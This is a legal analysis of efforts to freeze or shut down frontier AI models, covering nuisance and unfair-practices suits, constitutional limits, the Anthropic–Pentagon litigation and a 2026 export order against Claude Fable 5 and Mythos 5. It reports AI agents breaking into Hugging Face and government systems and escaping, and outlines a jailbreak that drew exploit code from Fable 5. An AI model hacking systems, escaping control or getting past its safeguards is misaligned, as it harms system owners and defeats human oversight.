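A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as health or safety. A government that sues over one must show that the defendant caused or contributed to it, and that it is serious enough to outweigh the usefulness of the defendant's conduct. The judge can then order the defendant to abate the nuisance, either by ending it or by paying to clean it up. Historically, judges often used this power to close brothels and polluting factories. A private person can usually sue only after suffering a special injury, different from everyone else's.

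States and cities have tried to extend this law to products, with mixed results. In 2008 the Rhode Island Supreme Court threw out a verdict against former makers of lead pigment, partly because they no longer controlled the pigment by the time it poisoned children. But in 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million.

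The opioid cases split in a similar way. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. In 2022 a federal judge found that Walgreens had contributed to a public nuisance in San Francisco by filling suspicious prescriptions. Drug companies have paid tens of billions of dollars in settlements, but these reflect the risk the companies saw in litigation and don't establish that nuisance law applies.

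Even the plaintiffs who won mostly got money. No court in these cases ordered a manufacturer to stop developing new products, and lead paint had been off the market for decades by the time those cases came to trial. The newest large win, New Mexico's case against Meta, also mostly brought money. Tom's Hardware reports that the state obtained a $567 million nuisance abatement order in August 2026, on top of a $375 million jury penalty.

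Lack of control, which defeated the Rhode Island case, is less of a problem for plaintiffs suing over AI. A developer that serves a model from data centres can change it or shut it down, so it cannot defend itself by saying the product had left its control, unless it has published the model's weights. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were working for OpenAI itself. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI has argued, in private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for criminal use of factual information. The second argument does not help OpenAI where no human user committed the crime.

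The requirement of a public right is harder to meet. Hugging Face's right to keep intruders out of its servers is private, and many separate break-ins do not obviously amount to a public nuisance. Plaintiffs would have a stronger argument if they relied on the attempted attacks on government systems, or on an attack that disrupted a service that many people depend on.

Florida's suit also faces an unfavorable state precedent. Miami-Dade County sued gun makers for nuisance and asked for an order that they redesign their guns. In 2001 a state appeals court rejected the suit as an attempt to regulate guns through the courts. Florida trial judges must follow that ruling unless the appeals court for their own district has decided otherwise. Unlike the county, Uthmeier is the state's chief lawyer and can rely on a statute, but requiring OpenAI to get a third party's approval for new models looks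 a lot like regulation.

### Unfair-practices law and who may use it

Every American state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the broad wording of these statutes suits them to new problems. In Florida a practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. The attorney general, Uthmeier, can sue to stop such a practice. He argues that because the statute expressly authorises injunctions, he needs to prove only a substantial likelihood of winning, without separately showing irreparable harm.

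The statute may not cover training, though. It applies to "trade or commerce", which the legislature defined as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something. OpenAI does all of that with ChatGPT, but a model still in training is not yet on offer to anyone in Florida. Uthmeier could argue that training is the first stage of a consumer business, but the law supports a ban on release more clearly than a ban on development.

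California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act or practice. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff sue under this law over a violation of another law. The nonprofits can therefore rely on nuisance and computer-access law without bringing a claim under either. Otherwise, as private plaintiffs, they would need a special injury to sue over a public nuisance. A private plaintiff who wins under the Unfair Competition Law can get an injunction and the return of money, but not damages.

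Since California voters narrowed the right to sue in 2004, a private plaintiff must have been injured and have lost money or property because of the practice. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to respond to the dangers of the companies' models. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. The group must have spent the money on its existing mission, not on preparing the lawsuit. An organisation founded to campaign about AI will have to show that the companies' conduct made it do work it would not otherwise have done.

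The nonprofits would have a much harder time suing in federal court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that a group cannot acquire standing, the right to bring a case, by spending its own money to oppose something. That decision is probably part of why the nonprofits chose a state court and a state statute.

### Would the nonprofits probably win?

To get an early order, the plaintiffs have to file a motion in addition to their complaint, as Uthmeier did. If the nonprofits do so, the San Francisco judge will apply California's two-part test, in which a strong showing on one part can make up for a weaker showing on the other. The two parts cover most of the four federal factors, and the companies' lawyers would argue about all of them.

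On the merits, the nonprofits' best argument is that agents have illegally broken into other people's computers and that the companies cannot blame the agents. The nonprofits can add that the companies are still building stronger agents without a reliable way to control them. A judge might well accept that the break-ins were unlawful.

But the order the plaintiffs want would forbid something else, training a more capable model, which no California statute prohibits. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI mostly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the companies will say that the legislature considered the danger and chose disclosure. They can also invoke a California doctrine that lets a judge refuse relief under the Unfair Competition Law when granting it would mean doing the work of a regulatory agency, and setting a capability ceiling for an industry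 comes close to that. A judge could plausibly find the break-ins unlawful and still think the freeze unlikely to survive a trial.

### Proving a catastrophe before it happens

Irreparable harm looks at first like the easiest factor to show, since nobody can compensate the dead. The plaintiffs also quote a November securities filing in which Anthropic, a defendant, said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. That nearly concedes that money would not be enough, which a plaintiff usually has to argue.

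The difficulty is showing that the harm is likely to happen before the trial ends. Federal judges have been unreceptive so far. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer representing himself, sued in 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The judge emphasised each "could" and "may" in Hunt's predictions and found them too speculative. She also found he had not shown that AI threatened him any differently from other residents. She cited a 2024 California case in which another judge told plaintiffs worried about AI that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Hunt filed an amended complaint and asked again for a restraining order in October 2025, and the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion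 For Restraining Order* (2025).

The nonprofits have a stronger case than Hunt does because the federal rules on standing don't apply to them and they can cite a year of incidents. But the damage from those incidents was repairable, and the companies will argue that predicting the end of civilisation from a hacked server requires a long series of guesses.

Older pollution cases give the plaintiffs some help. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste landfill and dig up its contents, although it had not yet hurt anyone, because experts thought serious harm was highly probable. One judge wrote separately that courts should require less probability when the potential harm is more severe. The nonprofits need that rule, but it comes from one judge's opinion in another state.

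A federal case from the 1970s may be a better guide to what a cautious judge would do. A mining company was dumping waste with asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, and scientists disagreed about how dangerous it was. The trial judge closed the plant. The appeals court suspended the closure within days. It then decided that the risk justified ordering the company to stop dumping, but gave it a reasonable time to find another way to dispose of the waste.

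### Executives' warnings as evidence

Much of the evidence of danger comes from the defendants. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* lists some of the statements in the nonprofits' case, including Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of a disastrous outcome. Uthmeier also uses such statements, telling the judge that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

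A plaintiff can generally use an executive's statement against the executive's own company without calling the executive as a witness. The statement would not automatically count against other companies, so Amodei's 25% estimate does little to prove a case against Google. Statements by former employees are weaker still. Uthmeier quotes Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", but Coxon no longer speaks for either and would probably have to testify.

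These warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a risk, but weaker evidence of how large it is or when it would arrive. Amodei's estimate has no date, while a preliminary injunction concerns the next year or two. Altman's remark is more than a decade old. The most useful statement in either case may be one from Paul Christiano, whom Uthmeier identifies as the newest member of OpenAI's board. Christiano saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. His statement addresses timing and a particular defendant, though a "meaningful" risk is still some way short of a likely one.

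The companies can fairly answer that their leaders were asking governments for rules that bind everyone. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk said in October that they supported an industrywide slowdown, which is not the same as consenting to an order against oneself. A judge might also worry that executives will stop giving public warnings if those warnings become grounds for an injunction. Still, it is odd for a company to tell the United Nations that a danger is real, as Altman did in September, and then tell a judge that it is speculative.

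### The cost of a freeze, and the rivals it would miss

The nonprofits' proposed order leaves the companies' current products alone, which helps the nonprofits on the balance of hardships. Revenue from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini would continue. Anthropic is short of compute, so it could probably sell some of the capacity it could no longer use for training. The companies would still lose a great deal. They have signed contracts for years of capacity on the assumption that better models will follow, and a freeze might ruin a training run already under way.

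California has a bond requirement much like the federal one, and four nonprofits could cover only a tiny part of what five of the world's largest AI developers might lose. If the judge required a bond for the full amount, the request would fail even if the judge thought it had merit.

The public interest question depends largely on developers who are not in the case. The judge in Hawaii doubted that an order against OpenAI would help Hunt at all, because other companies with comparable systems could carry on. Hunt replied that stopping a major contributor to a problem helps even if others remain, and cited a Supreme Court case on greenhouse gases. The judge rejected the comparison because Congress had specifically authorised that kind of suit.

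By suing five developers, the nonprofits answer much of the objection that a freeze would only help a developer's rivals. But they leave out Amazon and Microsoft, which also build models, and the Chinese developers, whom a San Francisco judge could hardly reach. The companies will argue that a freeze would hand the lead to rivals who may be less careful and who answer to no American court. The nonprofits' best reply is that the defendants are at the frontier, so freezing them would delay the most dangerous systems even if others eventually caught up. The strength of that reply depends on how far behind the others are, and a judge would need expert evidence on it. If they are only months behind, the freeze would delay those systems by only months.

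### How a judge would supervise it

An order not to build anything "more capable" needs a way to measure capability. A new model may be better at programming and worse at medical questions. A developer can also make an existing model more capable without retraining it, by giving it better tools or more computing time per question. Nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until its training is well advanced, so a company might not know it was in breach until it was too late. It is also unclear whether the ceiling would be the best model a company sells or a stronger one it uses only internally. The music publishers' motion against Anthropic failed partly because of similar vagueness.

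A judge could replace the phrase with something easier to check, such as a limit on the computing used in a single training run, though this would allow a model that improved by other means. Inspectors would still need access to the companies. When Microsoft settled its antitrust case with the US government, the court's order set up a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code. A similar committee could read AI companies' training logs and compare them with compute providers' records. It would need to cover five companies, several of which run their own data centres.

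Jane Doe's request that the same San Francisco court keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT involved a specific person, danger and remedy. A judge who took the agents' break-ins seriously could consider a similarly specific order that bars companies from training agents with a route to the open internet, and requires them to report any escape promptly and pass an outside audit before running large groups of agents again. Because the order would respond to incidents already on record, the companies would find it harder to call it speculative. It would slow some training but not stop it.

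## Constitutional limits on stopping a model

A developer can challenge an order to stop a model under the US Constitution, even when a statute appears to authorize the order. The developer might argue that the order suppresses speech, that it never got a fair hearing, that one state is trying to regulate the others, or that Congress never granted the power. None of these arguments helps against a cloud company that chooses on its own to drop a customer.

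Most of the precedents are about newspapers, bookshops and encryption. The main exception is Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, in which two courts reached opposite results on closely related orders.

### Whether a model counts as speech

If a government restricts speech because of its content, American courts apply strict scrutiny. The government has to prove a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive measure would serve it, and it usually fails. If the government has another aim and burdens speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary. Governments often win under that test. Neither test applies to a rule about conduct that has no expressive element.

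Developers tend to start by arguing that code is speech. In the 1990s American export rules treated encryption software as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that source code is speech. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas. The panel struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it happens, because officials could refuse a licence without firm standards or a deadline and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

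Bernstein's case is weak authority for the claim that code is speech, though people often cite it for that. The panel limited its ruling to source code and added that not all software is expressive. The full Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

In 2001, the federal appeals court in New York reviewed an injunction that film studios had won against a hacker magazine for posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but upheld the injunction under intermediate scrutiny, because the order dealt with what the program did when run. A regulator who wants to stop a frontier model is nearly always worried about what the model can do, so the DVD case seems a better fit than Bernstein's.

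A developer can defend source code as speech more easily than weights, because nobody reads weights as they would read a program. A developer that publishes its weights can at least argue that it is communicating with the researchers who study them, but one that keeps them secret can hardly make that argument. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein concluded in a 2024 Lawfare article that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

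The developer has a better argument based on what the model writes. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social networks could remove or demote posts. A majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a company expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts in a feed. A developer makes somewhat similar choices when it trains a model to refuse some requests and how to answer others. But the justices sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were valid. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decisions to an AI tool.

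A trial judge faced the question more directly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, died by suicide. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. She refused because she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed either point.

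Scholars also disagree about whether AI output is protected speech. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with rights is speaking when a model writes something its designers neither wrote nor foresaw. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), would protect much of this output, partly for the sake of its readers.

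Readers' rights probably matter most when an order would take a whole service offline, but the government has a strong precedent for such orders in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had told TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the United States, where about 170 million people used it. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and unanimously upheld the law, because Congress had good reason to worry about Chinese access to Americans' data regardless of what people posted. A government that took a model offline over its hacking ability would rely on this case. It would still have to explain why a narrower measure would not be enough, and TikTok's owner could have saved the service by selling it, an option a model's developer might not have.

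### Orders that come before publication

In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed an order only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

The best-known technical publication to fail that test is Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was about to print in March 1979. Morland had pieced the account together without access to classified documents. Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He did not think the article would teach anyone to build a bomb unaided, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster, and that a mistake on his part could end in nuclear war. He could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which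 expressly allows such injunctions, whereas the government's lawyers had no such statute in 1971. The order lasted about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed much the same information, and no appeals court ruled on Warren's decision.

*United States v. Progressive* could help a government stop a developer from publishing weights that would make weapons easier to build, since nobody can recall published weights. It is less useful against a model that a developer serves from its own data centres. A judge can order the developer to shut down a hosted model later, so it is harder to argue that the order must come before deployment. The case is weak support for either use because it is one trial judge's ruling about a secret that became public anyway.

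Two Supreme Court cases bear on the plaintiffs' claim that AI development is a public nuisance. In 1931 the Court struck down an order that had shut a Minneapolis newspaper as a nuisance for printing scandal. In 1986 it saw no First Amendment problem when New York officials closed an adult bookshop as a nuisance because customers used it for prostitution. New York's highest court then protected the bookshop under the state constitution. An order against an AI developer looks more like the bookshop case if it is based on AI agents breaking into servers, and more like the newspaper case if it is based on what ChatGPT tells its users.

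### How strict a judge should be

TechFreedom, a technology think tank, argues for strict scrutiny of limits on AI development. Its argument is stronger than the cases on computer code suggest. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper because it singled out the press, even though ink and paper are not speech. By that reasoning, a state could not avoid the First Amendment by banning the training of models and leaving their answers alone. Much of what regulators fear from a model is also information, such as how to make a pathogen, and a rule that depends on what a model tells people regulates content. For much the same reason, the Court in 2010 applied a test stricter than intermediate scrutiny to a ban on advising terrorist groups. It upheld the ban, so a law can survive demanding review.

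Those who think speech law leaves room for safety rules can point to the advance controls it already allows. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship law but said a valid one would require the censor to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and go to court to make a ban final. A licence for frontier models could include the same safeguards, which would fix most of what the judges objected to in Bernstein's case.

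Governments also restrict research. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone works it out, even in a private laboratory. A 1951 statute lets officials order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Judges have seldom reviewed either power, so the survival of both is only modest evidence that similar restrictions on AI research would be constitutional.

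Courts seem most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to an order that depends on what a model can do, such as a ban on offering a model with serious hacking ability until it passes an audit. An order that depends on what the model writes about a subject would probably face strict scrutiny. The freeze that four nonprofits want from a San Francisco judge does not depend on content, but it could fail even intermediate scrutiny because it would also stop more capable models that pose no particular danger.

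European judges use proportionality instead of fixed levels of scrutiny. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict expression if the restriction is provided for by law and necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints very carefully but does not rule them out.

### Notice, hearings and what a developer owns

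Governments in the United States must follow a fair procedure before they take away someone's liberty or property. How much procedure they must follow depends on how important that liberty or property is, how likely a mistake is, and how much of a burden extra safeguards would be for the government.

To claim due process, a developer must first show a protected interest, and hoping for a benefit is not enough. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that a lecturer with a one-year contract had no property interest in getting another year. Likewise, a developer that applies for a licence to release a model would have no protected interest in the licence until the agency granted it. After that, the agency would have to follow a fair procedure to revoke it.

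Most American releases need no licence today, so the developer would have to rely on its property interest in the model itself. Trade secrets can be property, and weights that a company keeps confidential probably qualify as soon as training produces them. An order against a training run that has not begun takes less from the company, though it could still claim an interest in its contracts for chips and buildings.

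The closest precedent is a 2014 ruling on wind farms by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2012 President Obama had ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind projects near a Navy site in Oregon on national security grounds. The court ruled that because Ralls already owned the projects under state law, the government should have shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The judges did not dispute that the president could order the sale.

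In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a federal power to shut down surface mines immediately if they endangered the public, because the owner could get a prompt hearing later. An agency could likewise halt a model that was breaking into computers before holding a hearing. Due process can delay a halt or force the government to explain it, but if a court blocks an order for lack of a hearing, a government with good evidence can hold one and reissue the order.

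### How far one state can reach

In 1996 the Supreme Court threw out a $2 million punitive award that Alabama's courts had approved against BMW, which had sold repainted cars as new across the country. Among other things, the justices held that a state may not punish a company to change its lawful conduct in other states. OpenAI could use that reasoning against Florida's request for limits on model development, if the training happens outside Florida.

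Companies also used to rely on older cases in which the Supreme Court struck down state laws that controlled business outside the state. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made those cases less useful. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, though nearly all of its pork came from other states. The Court upheld the ban and refused to treat a state law as invalid merely because it changes what companies do elsewhere. A state can therefore probably set safety conditions for models sold there, even if the developer then finds it easier to change the model everywhere. A direct ban on training in another state would go further than the pork law did. California has a better claim than Florida to regulate development because Anthropic and OpenAI make their decisions there, wherever the chips are.

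### Whether anyone granted the power

President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ordered him to give them back, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president who announced a halt to AI training without a statute authorizing it would have the same problem.

Agencies face a related difficulty when they stretch an old statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could claim power over a question of great economic and political significance. A general halt on frontier models would surely count as such a question, though an order against one dangerous product might not.

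### Anthropic against the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it did not think Claude could do either job safely. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

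Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so the ban, read literally, would have cut Anthropic off from its main cloud suppliers, even though nobody had ordered Anthropic itself to stop anything.

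The formal designation followed on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each statute in a different court. It sued over one in San Francisco, together with the wider bans, and over the other in the D.C. Circuit.

Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in San Francisco on 26 March. Her opinion, which a forum user posted in full as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, notes that both sides accepted the Pentagon's freedom to drop Claude and find another vendor. She thought the government had probably broken the law by going further. Her main reason was retaliation, since the First Amendment bars officials from punishing someone for speaking out. Hegseth's announcement attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and an internal memo tied the rise in risk to the company's "hostile manner through the press". Before the dispute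 became public, the same department had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after an 18-month review.

The government's lawyer told Judge Lin that he knew of no statute that authorised the ban on contractors and that Hegseth's statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". Yet the government would not agree to an order against the ban. Anthropic showed that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled within days. In the accompanying order, Lin (2026) restored the position as it was on 27 February, before the announcements, and did not require the department to use Claude.

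She made the result final on 27 August. By then the government had largely abandoned its original fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. So an order telling a developer to halt a model might not stop copies that its customers already run.

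Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The label damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, which together deprived it of a protected liberty interest. The government had shown no emergency that would excuse it from giving notice first. The department had also failed to consider less drastic measures, as the statute requires, and had taken its risk assessment from the official negotiating the contract.

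If Anthropic had won on narrower grounds, it might have remained under the ban. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had ruled for Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had listed as a military company without adequate notice, but the court sent the listing back to the department without cancelling it. Lin cancelled Anthropic's designation because she found it unlawful in substance as well. She rejected only the claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, because Anthropic had barely argued it.

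### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had been sceptical from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. Differences between the statutes helped the government. The law in the San Francisco case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain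 tasks, and that its motives did not matter.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the majority's constitutional reasoning. The majority found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of its decision and let it respond, and that it had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, regardless of what the company had said about AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not mean to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

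On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction, which the Ninth Circuit had put on hold, was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

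For now, both rulings stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and military contractors, including the cloud companies, may do business with Anthropic outside their defence work.

### What a neutral safety order would face

Lin's ruling shows that a judge will protect a developer when officials try to isolate it as punishment. It is much less useful against an order issued because a model is dangerous, since a retaliation claim depends on the officials' motive. Lin distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision upholding an executive order against unions, where hostile remarks in a set of talking points did not outweigh a real security reason. An agency that acted after a serious hacking incident and did not comment on the company's opinions would have a similar defence.

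Neither court decided whether Claude is speech. Lin protected Amodei's and the company's criticism of the government, and she expressly left aside Anthropic's argument that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint. She also left aside whether Anthropic had a property interest at stake, so a developer that lost the right to offer a model but suffered no damage to its reputation could not rely on her reasoning alone.

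An agency could even use the Washington ruling. If training a model counts as manipulating it, officials can treat a developer's design choices as a security risk. But the judges were interpreting a procurement law, and keeping a product out of the Pentagon is a much smaller step than keeping it from the public.

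## The export order that took two models offline in June 2026

While Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in two courts, the Commerce Department issued an order that took the company's two newest models offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. No judge reviewed the order before or after it took effect.

### From release to shutdown

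On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. To keep the public from using that ability, the company used smaller AI systems called classifiers to block requests to Fable 5 that looked like hacking.

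Officials already distrusted Anthropic over who could use an earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. According to *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), the White House says it first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the order, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

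Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main compute providers, set off the order. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day and added that the hacking ability of every lab's frontier models worried him. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

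On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 pm Eastern time the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic left them running. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to both models, though Anthropic's other models stayed in service. Lutnick's agency did not go to court before forcing the withdrawal of a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

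The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. A senior White House official told Politico, in remarks that IAPP repeats, that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's side says the government had never before suggested that Fable was a security threat. Both accounts could be true, because the earlier threat concerned who was using Mythos, and the government's complaint about Fable's safeguards seems to have reached the company only on the day of the order.

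### What the bypass exposed

The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested other models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask.

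Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the report down, but anyone with the report could repeat most of its comparison. The government has published no analysis of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control agency, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

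The government may have reasonably feared that someone would get past all of Fable's safeguards, which would give them something close to Mythos because the two share an underlying model. Amazon's report of a narrow bypass was weak evidence that a complete one was near. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) concedes that people will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The company's main objection was that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. That distinction would justify singling out Mythos, but it applies to Fable only if the bypass gave users abilities that other models lacked.

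### How a licence requirement became a worldwide shutdown

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch broad power over exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS normally publishes a rule that lists an item, and exporters then apply for licences. BIS can skip the rule by sending an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

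Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, reports that he also threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter also covered deemed exports, in which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to release either model to a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office, just as it did for a customer in Toronto, unless the engineer was a permanent resident of the United States, whom the regulations do not treat as foreign.

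The letter's terms allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have kept out most customers abroad, but not foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone. A developer that already verified its users' citizenship could have complied and kept most of its American service.

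The shutdown also affected allies. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### The terms of return

In the days after the order, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, but talks stalled in the first week. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build.

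Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Anthropic described the listed organisations as American and said they operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction.

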